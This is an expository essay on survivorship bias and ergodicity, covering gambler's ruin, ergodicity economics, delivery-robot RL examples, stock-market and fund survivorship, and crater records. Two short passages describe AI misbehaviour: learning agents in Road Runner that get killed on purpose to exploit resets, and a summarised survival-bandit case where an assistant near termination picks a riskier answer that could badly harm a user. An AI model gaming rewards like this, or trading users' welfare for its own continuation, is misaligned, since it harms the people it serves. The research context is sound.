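| HHH | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HHT | 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| HTH | 2, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| HTT | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The four that begin with T | 0 | 1 each | 0 |

All eight sequences are equally probable, and only the first three avoid ruin. Heads make up 7 of the 9 tosses in those three, or 78%, although the coin is fair. The ruined gamblers made seven tosses in total and got one head. Adding these to the survivors' tosses gives 8 heads in 16, which is the true rate of 50%.

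The gamblers' counts have to be added together before dividing. The average of the eight gamblers' individual frequencies is 1/3, because half of them stopped after a single tail. Abraham Wald, who worked on the bombers, proved the general rule that the expected number of heads equals the chance of heads times the expected number of tosses, provided that the expected number of tosses is finite and gamblers cannot foresee the next toss when they decide whether to stop. As with the eruptions, 7/9 is a prediction for a coin known to be fair, and it gives a survivor with an unknown coin no reason to adjust its estimate. The price histories of stock markets that never closed are selected in a similar way.

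### Many players and one player

Ruin is an extreme case of a more general difference between the *ensemble average*, which is the mean over many agents at one moment, and the *time average*, which is the mean over one agent's whole life. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic when the average reward of infinitely many agents at any one step equals the average reward of a single agent over infinitely many steps. Otherwise, the process is *non-ergodic*. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use "non-ergodic" more loosely, mainly for processes whose past data do not support predictions about their future. That is a separate problem, because changed conditions can make a record misleading even if every agent survived to contribute to it.

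The usual illustration is a coin bet in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* by Peters and Gell-Mann (2014). A player stakes everything on each toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The mean of the two growth factors is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. If each player starts with $100, the mean after 100 rounds is about $13,150.

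But a typical player gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5.1% a round. The median player has 52 cents left after 100 rounds. Coming out ahead takes at least 56 heads in 100 tosses, which about 14% of players get. After 1,000 rounds, roughly 1 in 7,000 players is ahead. The mean keeps growing because the winnings of these few are enormous.

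The result depends on whether gains and losses scale with the player's wealth. If the player gained a fixed $50 or lost a fixed $40 each round, the average gain across players would be $5 a round, and each player's own average over time would also approach $5. Peters and Gell-Mann consider the multiplicative version closer to how real wealth behaves. Their additive version lets wealth fall below zero, and if the player can't borrow, it becomes gambler's ruin again.

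Learning programs can make ruinous choices on the multiplicative bet. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) used proximal policy optimization, a common trial-and-error method, to train a program to choose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round. They then ran it 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from a wealth of 100. Median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they trained the program again and rewarded growth in the logarithm of its wealth, the median rose to 5,645.

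If the player stakes a fraction F, one head and one tail together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

A typical player's growth is highest at F = 0.25, at about 0.6% a round. At F = 0.5 a typical player breaks even, and at any larger stake loses money. The Kelly criterion is the rule of staking the fraction with the fastest long-run growth. A constant stake of 25% would have given a median of almost 50,000, so the retrained program had learned to bet well below the ideal. The first program did well at what it was trained to do. Its mean over a million runs was about 48,000, three times the retrained program's mean over 100 runs, but that mean came from a small number of very lucky runs.

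No player of this game is ruined, because wealth shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Every player keeps tossing and records heads about half the time, so the bet involves no survivorship bias even though it is non-ergodic.

### Ergodicity economics and its critics

Economists usually model a rational person as maximising *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of how much each outcome is worth to that person. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that an average over possible outcomes matters to an individual only if the individual belongs to a large group that shares its winnings, or if the average matches what happens to one person over time. They instead define rationality as maximising the time-average growth of wealth, which requires a description of how the gamble repeats but no utility function. For bets that multiply wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.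 Daniel Bernoulli proposed much the same quantity in the eighteenth century to describe how people feel about money. Research based on Peters and Gell-Mann's approach is now called ergodicity economics.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, and it can do so for one person making one decision. The average never has to occur, over a lifetime or across a group. They add that economists have long studied choices that unfold over time, such as how much to save at each stage of life, using criteria more detailed than a growth rate.

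They also construct a case in which following the growth rule leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a fraction of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. Under B the person has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. The expected change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 a round under A and about −19 under B, so the growth rule favors A.

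The rule is meant for the long run, but it fails there too. After 10,000 rounds A has destroyed everything for certain, while B leaves a 37% chance of an immense fortune. This happens because a growth rate treats different degrees of having nothing as important. When a loss is total, the logarithm of wealth is minus infinity, so the rule gives a one-in-a-billion chance of total loss the same score as an even chance. Peters and Gell-Mann write that they did not develop their methods for a bet after which the player dies. They regard such bets as atypical, but these are the main case for anyone studying ruin.

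The experimental evidence is thin. Meder and colleagues gave participants in Denmark about $150 and had them choose between pairs of gambles over 312 rounds. In one treatment the gambles added to or subtracted from their money, and in the other they multiplied it. Participants took less risk in the multiplicative treatment, as the growth rule predicts, and Peters has cited the study in support of the theory. Doctor and colleagues object that Meder and colleagues analysed every choice as though it were the only one, although participants received a single payment at the end, based on ten randomly chosen rounds and capped at about $560. They also think multiplied gambles are harder to assess, and that people tend to avoid what they can't assess.

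*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory, using an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Let m be the risky asset's expected return above the safe one, and s its volatility. An investor who maximises growth puts the fraction m/s² of their wealth into the risky asset. An investor who maximises expected utility, with a standard utility function, puts in m/(a s²), where a measures their aversion to risk, so the two agree only when a = 1. If m is 5% and s is 20%, then under the growth rule everyone should borrow and invest 125% of their wealth, while under expected utility an investor with a = 3 should invest 42%.

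Toda calls the theory pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions. He points out that it offers no way to solve a simple problem of saving and investing over three periods of life, which a first-year doctoral student could set up with ordinary methods. The label seems too strong, since he describes the investment formula as testable. His complaint that the theory covers few problems is better founded.

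A further exchange appeared in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) described ergodicity economics as the older practice of maximising growth "with a new metaphysical justification", and argued that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Eleven authors, including Peters, answered in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They held that Ford and Kay had wrongly taken the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty is left. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) maintained that the reply had not answered their criticism.

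Toda's formulas help explain how both sides can think they are right about uncertainty. Over T years, the spread in an investor's average growth rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while the spread in the logarithm of final wealth grows in proportion to √T. For someone who holds only the risky asset for 25 years at a volatility of 20%, the standard deviation of the average yearly growth rate is just 4 percentage points. Yet final wealth one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times the median, and one standard deviation below is 37% of it.

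Peters and Gell-Mann are right that the mean of a large group can describe almost nobody in it. Whether economists had overlooked this is a separate question, and the delivery robot lets us check how much of the effect an ordinary expected value can account for.

### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step it takes. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, but it passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points, so it has the higher average for a single trip.

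A robot that always goes direct has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. The chance that it completes its kth trip is 0.99^k, which gives an expected lifetime total of

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 90 × 99 = 8,910

A robot on the safe route passes this total on its 112th trip and carries on earning.

If both robots plan for the same number of trips, the safe route becomes better well before that. For 22 trips the direct route has the higher expected total, 1,767 points against 1,760, but for 23 or more the safe route does. If both robots instead have the same amount of time, the safe route becomes better at 1,900 steps, or 95 safe trips, because direct trips take half as long. This calculation uses only expected values, which supports Doctor and colleagues. Comparing single trips is misleading because it assumes an intact robot at the start of each one, while an expected total over the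 whole life accounts for the deliveries lost when a robot is destroyed.

The time average also favors the safe route, but for a different reason. Every robot that keeps taking the direct route eventually stops working and earns nothing from then on, so its time average is zero, against 80 on the safe route. For a large group of robots that nobody replaces, the ensemble average on trip k is 90 × 0.99^k, which also falls to zero. The direct route therefore meets Baumann and colleagues' weaker definition, *asymptotic ergodicity*, which compares the two averages only in the long run. The gap they describe is between the ensemble average of 89 on the first trip and a robot's time average of zero.

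An infinite time average can't rank the options in most real choices, because few routes are perfectly safe. If the safe route carried a hazard of 0.1% per trip, both time averages would be zero, although the expected lifetime totals would be 79,920 points for the safe route and 8,910 for the direct one. Learning programs usually give later rewards less weight, and if each trip counts for less than about 0.92 times as much as the one before, the direct route has the higher discounted total even though it eventually destroys the robot.

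For a company that replaces its robots, the average of 89 is the right starting point. Each direct trip costs the company, on average, 1% of the price of a robot, so the direct route earns more per trip as long as a replacement costs less than 910 points. The company is in the same position as a group that shares its winnings, for which Peters and Gell-Mann accept the ensemble average.

### Agents that plan for their own termination

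*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) examines how agents that plan optimally change their choices when they know they can be stopped. It studies them in a *survival bandit*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In a survival bandit, the payoffs also raise or lower a budget, and the process ends when the budget reaches zero.

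They found two opposing effects. Termination deprives the agent of all later rewards, which makes it cautious. But the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, so it ignores any part of a loss beyond that, which makes it reckless. When the budget is large enough, neither effect matters, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this falls as the end of the task approaches.

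One of their examples is an AI assistant that scores 10 points for a satisfied user, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. The user ends the conversation if the running total drops to zero. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an average of 7 points. An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an average of 4.5. Suppose the assistant has 10 points left and one answer to give. It can now lose only those 10 points, so the averages become 8 and 9, and it chooses the detailed answer. The harm to a very dissatisfied user is still the full −100. The delivery robot's score also omits a loss, because a destroyed robot scores zero for the trip regardless of what the owner paid for it.

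Jarne Ornia and colleagues, who presented the paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, also propose ways for the person in charge to remove these incentives. The agents in the paper start with a model of the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so they can calculate the chance of termination before they act.

Other researchers have tried to build the long-run growth of a single life into learning itself. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, added an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective, using a modified geometric mean over a sliding window of recent rewards. Their algorithm outperformed conventional ones in simulation, but their analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a state of ruin. In their 2026 survey, Baumann and colleagues describe this method and two others, one that learns a transformation of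 the rewards and one that repeats the same choice many times within a training episode. They note that all three have been applied only to relatively simple tasks so far. They add that the standard technique of maximising the average reward over an infinite horizon does not solve the coin bet, because it still takes an expectation first and so would stake everything.

### A robot that has survived 100 trips

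Now suppose nobody tells the delivery robot about the 1% hazard, so it has to rely on its own record. After 100 direct trips, a surviving robot has recorded 90 points a hundred times and has never recorded being destroyed.

A cautious designer might have the robot use *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases. When the hazard is known, CVaR favors the safe route for any fraction under 9%. For example, the worst 5% of direct trips consist of the 1% that end in destruction, with a score of zero, and another 4% that score 90. Their average is 72, which is below the safe route's 80. If CVaR is calculated from a survivor's record, which includes no destruction, it favors the direct route.

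| Points per trip | Direct route, true hazard | Direct route, survivor's record | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.1 | 90 | 80 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 72 | 90 | 80 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| Time average | 0 | 90 | 80 |

Every measure now favours the direct route. Greater caution makes no difference, because the recorded outcomes here are all 90, so their average is 90 however much weight it puts on the worst. Taking logarithms or looking only at the worst case fails for the same reason. However it weights the recorded outcomes, a measure of risk can't add one that is missing.

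Suppose the robot corrects its estimate of the hazard but still maximises points per trip. Starting from a uniform prior, it estimates a mean hazard of 1/102 after 100 trips, which happens to be very close to the truth. It then expects the direct route to average 89.1 points a trip, and takes it again. If the robot instead maximises its time average or its lifetime total, but still estimates the hazard as zero from its record, it expects 90 points a trip forever and also takes the direct route.

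The robot chooses the safe route only if it makes both changes, weighing every hazard that its survival leaves plausible and adding up the points it can expect over its remaining life. Its chance of surviving another 100 direct trips is then 101/201, or about 50%, and the safe route has the higher expected total over any horizon of 26 trips or more. Deciding what to maximise once the risk is known (the ergodicity problem) is separate from finding out whether it is known (the survivorship problem), and solving one does not solve the other.

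A company that replaces its lost robots can still make the survivorship error, even though the ensemble average is the right quantity for it to use. Suppose it loses 2,000 points for each robot it replaces. The direct route then averages 89.1 − 20 = 69.1 points a trip, which is worse than the safe route. But if the company's only data are the logs of the robots that come back, it will find 90 points a trip and no losses, and send the whole fleet on the direct route through the crowd.

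Baumann and colleagues add a complication that links the two problems more closely. The robot may be working in a small town or a big city, where the hazard differs, and a policy that suits their average may suit neither. They conclude that the robot should learn what is best for the place it is actually in. Suppose the hazard on the direct route is 0.1% per trip in the town and 2% in the city. As in the game with the jars, surviving 100 direct trips is good evidence of being in the safer place. But the same 100 trips destroy 87% of the robots in the city, and without resets the destroyed robots can't use what they learned. With a map, the robots would have known which place they were in before the first trip.

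## What records of stock markets and asteroid craters show

Survivorship bias is easier to measure in stock markets than in asteroid impacts. When a revolution closes a stock exchange for good, records of its prices can survive in other countries. Economists can use them to work out what shareholders lost, add the failed markets back into their data, and measure how much relying on the surviving markets had skewed their estimates. No one has such a record for planets on which an asteroid ended all life. Geologists have only the craters of one planet where life survived, so they must look for gaps in that record.

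### Prices that never touched a floor

Over the past century, American shares have earned about 6% a year more than short-term, nearly riskless investments. Economists call this difference the *equity premium* and have long struggled to explain why investors would demand so much for bearing the risk. In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) showed that selection could produce some of the premium, since researchers usually measure returns in markets that have never collapsed.

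*Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann 2000) describes a model in which a price moves at random, with some average drift, above a fixed floor. A price that touches the floor stops for good, and a researcher sees only the prices that never touched it. These rose more than the average price did, because falling to the floor removes a price from the data. The higher the floor, the larger the bias.

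Amaya, Boudreault and McLeish (2017), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of first-passage structural credit risk models*, worked out the size of the bias for companies, which in their model go bankrupt when the value of their assets falls to a fixed level. Let z be the natural logarithm of the starting value divided by the floor, σ the volatility, T the number of years, and g the growth rate of a typical path, which is the expected return minus σ²/2. The chance of never touching the floor is

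S = Φ((gT + z)/(σ√T)) − e^(−2zg/σ²) × Φ((gT − z)/(σ√T))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Among the survivors, the estimated yearly return is too high by an average of

2z/(TS) × e^(−2zg/σ²) × Φ((gT − z)/(σ√T))

Every term here is positive, so the error is always upward. The table applies the formulas over ten years to an asset with an expected return of zero and a volatility of 30%.

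| Floor, as a share of the starting price | Paths that survive | Average yearly return estimated from the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 4% | 13.7% |
| 67% | 21% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 37% | 8.5% |
| 33% | 60% | 5.6% |

A longer record does not always reduce the bias. Amaya and colleagues prove that the bias fades with time if typical growth is zero or positive. It lasts longest for assets with negative typical growth, which are in the most danger, because growth measured among survivors approaches zero over a long period, however fast the typical path is falling. This asset is in that group, since its expected return is zero and σ²/2 is 0.045, so its typical path loses 4.5% a year.

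Brown and colleagues found that selection also distorts the pattern of returns, for example by creating a false link between risk and reward. With the floor at 67% of the starting price, the survivors' estimated return is 10.8% for an asset with 30% volatility and 5.5% for one with 20% volatility. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that the market pays people to bear risk, although the true average return on both is zero.

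Survivors also do better early in the record than late in it. For example, if a gambler starts with one coin and makes at most three fair tosses, three sequences avoid ruin. All three begin with heads, but only two have heads on the second toss, and only two on the third. The gambler is closest to ruin at the start, so selection is strictest there. In a share price, this pattern looks like evidence that returns depend on past returns, so statistical tests reject a random walk too often. Surviving prices also seem to return to a normal level after moving away from it, because the ones that kept falling have dropped out.

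### Mutual funds that closed

Many commercial databases of investment funds list only the funds still in operation. For *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues assembled monthly data on every known diversified American share fund from January 1962 to December 1995. By the end, 725 of the 2,071 funds had disappeared, 417 through mergers into other funds, 258 through liquidation, and the rest for other reasons. The funds that disappeared had earned about 4% a year less than the ones that remained.

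Carhart and colleagues compared the average return of surviving funds with that of all funds. The survivors' average was too high by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and by about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years.

They explain the increase by the way funds close. American funds seem to close after poor results over several years. If a single year's return below some threshold closed a fund, every year on a survivor's record would be above that threshold, and the bias would be the same in a sample of any length. Suppose instead that a fund gains or loses 10% each year with equal chance, and closes after two losing years in a row. A long-established survivor has a gain in the latest year about 62% of the time and in any given earlier year about 72% of the time, because a loss in an earlier year could have closed the fund if either the year before or the year after was also a loss.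 The survivors' average return is therefore about 2.4% in the latest year and 4.5% in the earlier ones, although the true average is zero. A longer sample contains more of the earlier years, so its bias is larger.

In this example, every loss on a survivor's record is followed by a gain, unless the loss came in the latest year. Survivors' returns therefore look less consistent from year to year than funds' returns really are. When Carhart and colleagues left out the funds that had closed, they found weaker evidence that good and bad performance persists. Their estimates of the bias are probably somewhat low, because they could find no returns for 53 of the missing funds.

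### When other agents' failures are evidence

Stambaugh (2011), in *Inference About Survivors*, argues that subtracting the 1% from a surviving fund's record is generally too large a correction. He simulated assets whose true average return was a random number between −20% and 20% a year, with a volatility of 15%. Each asset had 120 months of returns and survived if its total return over that time was better than −10%. Among the survivors with a true average of 5%, the mean recorded average was 6.3%, an upward bias of 1.3 percentage points. For survivors whose *recorded* average was 5%, the true averages also had a mean of 5%, so an investor looking at one of these records would not have needed to correct it.

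Both results are true, as they were for the eruptions. An investor who has an asset's returns can already see that they exceeded the threshold, so learning that the asset survived adds no information. Stambaugh reached this conclusion about assets more than a decade before Thomas argued the same about extinction.

Stambaugh also simulated pairs of assets in which only the one with the higher return survived. The assets' true average returns were unrelated in some pairs and equal in others.

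| How the asset survived | Bias when the true average is 5% | Correction needed when the recorded average is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Its total return was above −10% | 1.3 points | none |
| It beat an asset with an unrelated true average | 0.9 points | none |
| It beat an asset with the same true average | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

If two assets have the same true average return, the one that survived by outperforming the other was probably lucky, so its past returns exaggerate what it will earn in future. If their true averages are unrelated, the losing asset's return is only a random threshold that the survivor had to exceed, and survival is no reason to lower the estimate. Most cases lie between these extremes. Stambaugh's general rule is that the more an investor's uncertainty is shared across the assets, the more survival should lower the estimate. Subtracting the whole bias, the usual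 practice, is right only if every asset has the same true return and the investor knew nothing about that return beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to hazards. Of the thousand agents with a hazard of 0.001, about seven survived 5,000 steps. Starting from a uniform prior, each survivor would estimate its hazard as 1/5,002, or about 0.0002. If one of them learned that all thousand had the same hazard and that 993 had met ruin, it could divide those 993 failures by the group's total exposure of about 993,000 steps. The result is 0.001, five times its own estimate. But if each agent had drawn its hazard separately from a distribution the survivor already knew, the survivor would learn nothing about its own hazard from the 993 failures.

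Estimates of bankruptcy risk can vary widely with the correction used for survivorship bias. Amaya and colleagues estimated this risk for 13,794 listed American companies from share prices between 1979 and 2016. For the recession of the early 1980s, the standard method gave a 15% chance that a company would fail within a year. Treating survival as given, by dividing the probability of each company's record by its chance of surviving, raised the estimate to 40%. Amaya and colleagues consider this an overcorrection, and their own method gives 25%.

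Their method is meant to be right on average over many possible histories of a company whose prospects are fixed. By Stambaugh's argument, an investor who knew nothing about a company's prospects beyond its own history would do better to stay near the uncorrected estimate of 15%. In practice, investors also know about other companies, and a recession threatens many of them for similar reasons, so their failures are a reason to raise the estimate.

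### The American equity premium

Economists who measure the equity premium in the United States have picked one market out of many. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 countries going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the others was 0.8%.

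That comparison exaggerates how unusual the American record is for a typical investor, because the median gives a tiny market as much weight as a huge one. Goetzmann reports that stock prices outside the United States rose by 3.39% a year when countries are weighted by the size of their economies. That is less than one percentage point below the American rate, a gap he thinks is too small to explain the equity premium.

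Selection had a far larger effect on emerging markets. Jorion and Goetzmann found that many of these markets had existed decades earlier and then disappeared from international view. In the 11 for which they had earlier data, returns averaged 1.3% a year before an international agency judged them open to investors and 23.7% afterwards. Goetzmann allows that part of the difference may reflect real economic improvement, but a record that starts at the date of emergence omits the earlier years of low returns.

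Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, object that survival bias can explain little of the American equity premium. They derive how the average bias among surviving markets depends on a market's chance of surviving, and conclude that a large bias requires an unrealistically high chance of failure.

By a rough calculation, a large share of stock markets would have to fail for survivorship bias to raise measured growth by even 1 percentage point a year. If yearly returns have a volatility of 20%, a market's average growth rate over a century has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The bias is largest if the markets that fail are exactly the ones with the lowest growth. Even then, 30% of all markets would have to fail within the century for the survivors to beat the true average by 1 point a year. A bias of 2 points would require 62% of them to fail, and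 a bias of 4 points would require 94%. Wars and revolutions closed many exchanges in the twentieth century, but most of them reopened.

However, selection can matter even when every market is still trading. An economist who studies American shares because they did best leaves out the other 38 markets.

van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor*, estimate that survivorship explains about a third of the US equity premium. An earlier version of the paper, van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), describes the method in detail, and its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. It covers 55 countries from 1920 to March 2020 and defines a crash as a year in which shares lost more than 30%, after inflation and in dollars.

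Almost half of these markets stopped trading at some point. The 2020 paper records a loss of 100% for years in which a government took away shareholders' basic rights, including in Germany and Japan during the Second World War. Jorion and Goetzmann had assumed a loss of 75% when a market closed permanently.

Even this record omits some failures. Van Binsbergen and colleagues have no returns for Argentina before 1946 or Brazil before 1953, and they think data are more likely to be missing from bad times than good ones. The true crash rate abroad is therefore probably higher than the one they use, which would make their correction for the United States too small.

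### Learning about one country from the others

The American market crashed in 5% of the years. An investor who looked only at American history would take that as the risk. Van Binsbergen and colleagues instead use a *hierarchical model*, which treats each country's crash risk as a draw from a distribution that all countries share, and estimates that distribution from all the countries together. If it has parameters α and β, the estimate for one country is

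(crashes + α) / (years + α + β)

The fraction α/(α + β) is the crash risk of an average country, 9.25% a year. The sum α + β acts like years of experience that every country starts with. A country's estimated risk is therefore close to the average when its record is short, and moves toward its own crash frequency as the record gets longer.

The estimate for the United States rises from 5% to 6.43%, which implies that the experience of the other countries carries as much weight as roughly 50 years of American data. By the same arithmetic, a country with no crash in 100 years would have an estimated risk of about 3%, and one with no crash in 25 years about 6%. Neither Switzerland nor Morocco has a crash on record, but Morocco's estimated risk is higher because its record is much shorter.

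This version of the model assumes that countries' markets crash independently, but a depression or an oil crisis can hit many of them together. Such shared crashes are a milder version of a *common-cause hazard*, a hazard that can destroy all agents at once. Van Binsbergen and colleagues therefore split each country's risk into a part specific to that country and a part present only in bad years for the whole world, such as 1931, 1974 and 2008. They count a year as bad if more than a fifth of the markets crashed.

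Excluding the risk shared by all countries, the annual risk of a crash is 2.12% for the United States and 5.47% for the average country. In a bad year, every country's chance of a crash rises by 39 percentage points. Such years occur 9.7% of the time, so the total risk for the United States is about 2.1% + 0.097 × 39%, or 5.9% a year.

Pooling the countries gives a much less certain estimate of the shared part of the risk, because a century contains only about ten bad years, however many countries a researcher adds. In another version of the model, the investor has to infer which years were bad and whether their severity has changed. The estimates then show a break, most probably in 2008, after which a bad year raises every country's risk by 80 points instead of 25. If that higher level persists, the American risk is about 15% a year, more than twice the estimate from the simpler version.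 Van Binsbergen and colleagues leave open whether the change is permanent.

They use the crash risks to calculate the equity premium that American investors should have expected, given what was known at the time, and compare it with the actual premium. The actual premium was 6% a year, 2 points higher than expected. About half of the difference came from luck, because crashes that investors had reason to fear did not happen. The other half came from learning, because investors lowered their estimate of the risk as the quiet years accumulated and paid more for shares, which raised the recorded returns. An investor who expects the full 6% in future is assuming that prices will keep rising for this reason.

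The one-third estimate depends on this model of prices as well as on the crash data. Van Binsbergen and colleagues cannot directly observe what investors feared, so they assume that the perceived risk of economic disaster followed the same trend as the perceived risk of a crash. In the simplest version of the model, with ordinary degrees of risk aversion, a falling risk of disaster would lower share prices relative to dividends, so they need a more flexible description of investors' preferences to produce the rise. The correction to the crash rate is better supported than the split between luck and learning.

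The United States also looks less exceptional in one respect when van Binsbergen and colleagues compare countries. Using simple yearly averages, they find that American shares earned about what their exposure to worldwide market movements would predict. Jorion and Goetzmann relied mainly on compound growth, which volatility reduces, as in the coin bet.

### Missing craters

For asteroid impacts there are no failed cases to add to the data, so Ćirković and colleagues looked for signs of selection in Earth's own record. A very large impact within the last million years would have prevented anyone from being here to study it, but an equally large one two billion years ago might not have, because life would have had time to recover. The larger such an impact was, the longer ago it must have happened. A graph of crater size against time should therefore be empty in the upper right corner, where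 the largest recent craters would appear.

Ćirković and colleagues plotted the craters in the 2010 edition of the Earth Impact Database, a public catalogue, and found the corner for large, recent craters empty apart from one clear outlier. This was Chicxulub, the crater from the impact 65 million years ago that probably killed the dinosaurs. The researchers describe the graph as a possible illustration of the anthropic shadow. They note that the ages of many craters are poorly known, and they don't say how many craters the graph contains or test the pattern statistically.

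In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, several readers doubted that the pattern existed. One pointed out that it seemed to depend on two very large craters in the older half of the graph. Two impacts at random times would both fall in the older half one time in four. The third very large crater, Chicxulub, is in the recent half.

The same commenter then downloaded the data and redrew the graph, which took three attempts. The catalogue gives many ages and sizes as ranges, and a program that stripped out punctuation turned an age of 1,700 to 2,100 million years into 17 trillion years and a diameter of 6 to 13 km into 613 km. The corrected graph had a crater in the upper right quadrant. Medium-sized craters were, if anything, more common in recent times, perhaps because younger craters are easier to find. The commenter saw a faint downward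 trend in crater size after Chicxulub, mostly because of the three biggest craters, and no sign of a shadow in the last three million years.

An earlier attempt had appeared to show a clear shadow, but this was an effect of the axes. The commenter had plotted time on a logarithmic scale, which gives the period from 1 to 10 million years ago as much space as the period from 100 million to a billion years ago. Another reader explained the result using the example of craters at least 10 km wide that form at random, once every 2 million years on average. About 4 or 5 of them would fall in the first period and about 450 in the second, so the dots thin out toward the present. Larger craters are rarer, so their dots thin out sooner, which leaves the upper right corner of the graph empty even if no impact ever killed an observer.

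Better data on Earth's craters would not settle the question either, because the recent gap expected from survivorship bias is short compared with the time between giant impacts. Ćirković and colleagues cite evidence that life takes tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. Suppose recovery takes 30 million years and impacts of some deadly size happen on average once in 100 million years. Even without survivorship bias, the chance of no such impact in the last 30 million years would be e^(−0.3), or 74%. By the rule of three, the gap would have to be about 300 million years long to be surprising at the 5% level.

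Even a real gap in recent large impacts could have a cause other than survivorship bias. One participant in the discussion noted that the number of large objects crossing Earth's orbit has probably fallen over time, since an asteroid that hits one planet can't hit another. A gap with this cause would mean that the risk is lower today, whereas a gap due to selection would not.

The Moon could help to tell these explanations apart, since an impact there would not have killed anyone on Earth. If large impacts became rarer on both bodies at the same time, the supply of asteroids probably fell, while a decline only on Earth would suggest selection instead. The Moon's record is also relevant in the way that Stambaugh describes, because the same population of asteroids threatens both bodies, and an unusually quiet Earth would be a reason to raise the estimate of its risk toward the lunar rate. A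 participant in the discussion claimed that impacts on the Moon and Mars already show no strong selection on Earth, but when asked for a source cited only a general familiarity with the literature. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought the comparison was not yet feasible, because scientists could not precisely date a large set of lunar craters and most of the largest ones formed in an unusual period about 3.9 billion years ago.

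Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that sky surveys matter more than crater counts for estimating today's asteroid risk. A survey finds objects before they hit anything, so the number it finds does not depend on which impacts people survived. Craters remain useful for checking whether telescopes have missed a population of large, dark objects.

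## Experiments in which learning agents are reset after failure

When a researcher trains a program to play a video game, the game restarts each time the player dies, so the researcher can count the deaths and the program can learn from them. Geologists cannot rerun the Earth's history in this way to count the impacts that would have ended it.

Most of these programs use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Researchers divide the training into episodes, each of which runs from a starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. A reset then puts the game or the robot back at the start, but the program keeps what it has learned.

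When a learner is reset after failure, the failure ends only the episode, and the learner starts the next one with the failure in its memory. Suppose a learner has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step and plays ten episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Each episode lasts 632 steps on average and has a 63% chance of ending in failure. The learner can therefore expect about 6.3 failures in 6,320 steps, which matches the true rate. A learner that could not be reset and had survived would have recorded no failures.

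### What a reset has to achieve

An agent can learn from a failure only if its data include the fatal step and its score penalizes that step correctly. In Cart-Pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top and earns one point for every step until the pole falls. When it fails, it loses all the points it could still have earned. Other scoring rules reward failure. In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird flees from a coyote, and learning programs tend to discover that dying at a precise moment on the first level makes them repeat part of it. They score more there than on the harder second level, so they learn to get killed on purpose. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this exploit, which exists only because the game resets. The delivery robot's score had a similar fault, since it left out the price of a new robot.

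Training also has to cover the states that the agent will meet in use. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, a player can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the programs of the time might need 100 million frames (single images of the game) to reach all the rooms with ledges. An agent trained for a tenth as long could die many times in the early rooms and still have no experience of the later ones. An agent trained in a simulator that omits a hazard likewise gets no experience of that hazard.

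Finally, the reset has to undo all the damage. Restarting a video game does this, and replacing a wrecked robot does it for the cost of a new one, but no reset can undo an injury to a bystander.

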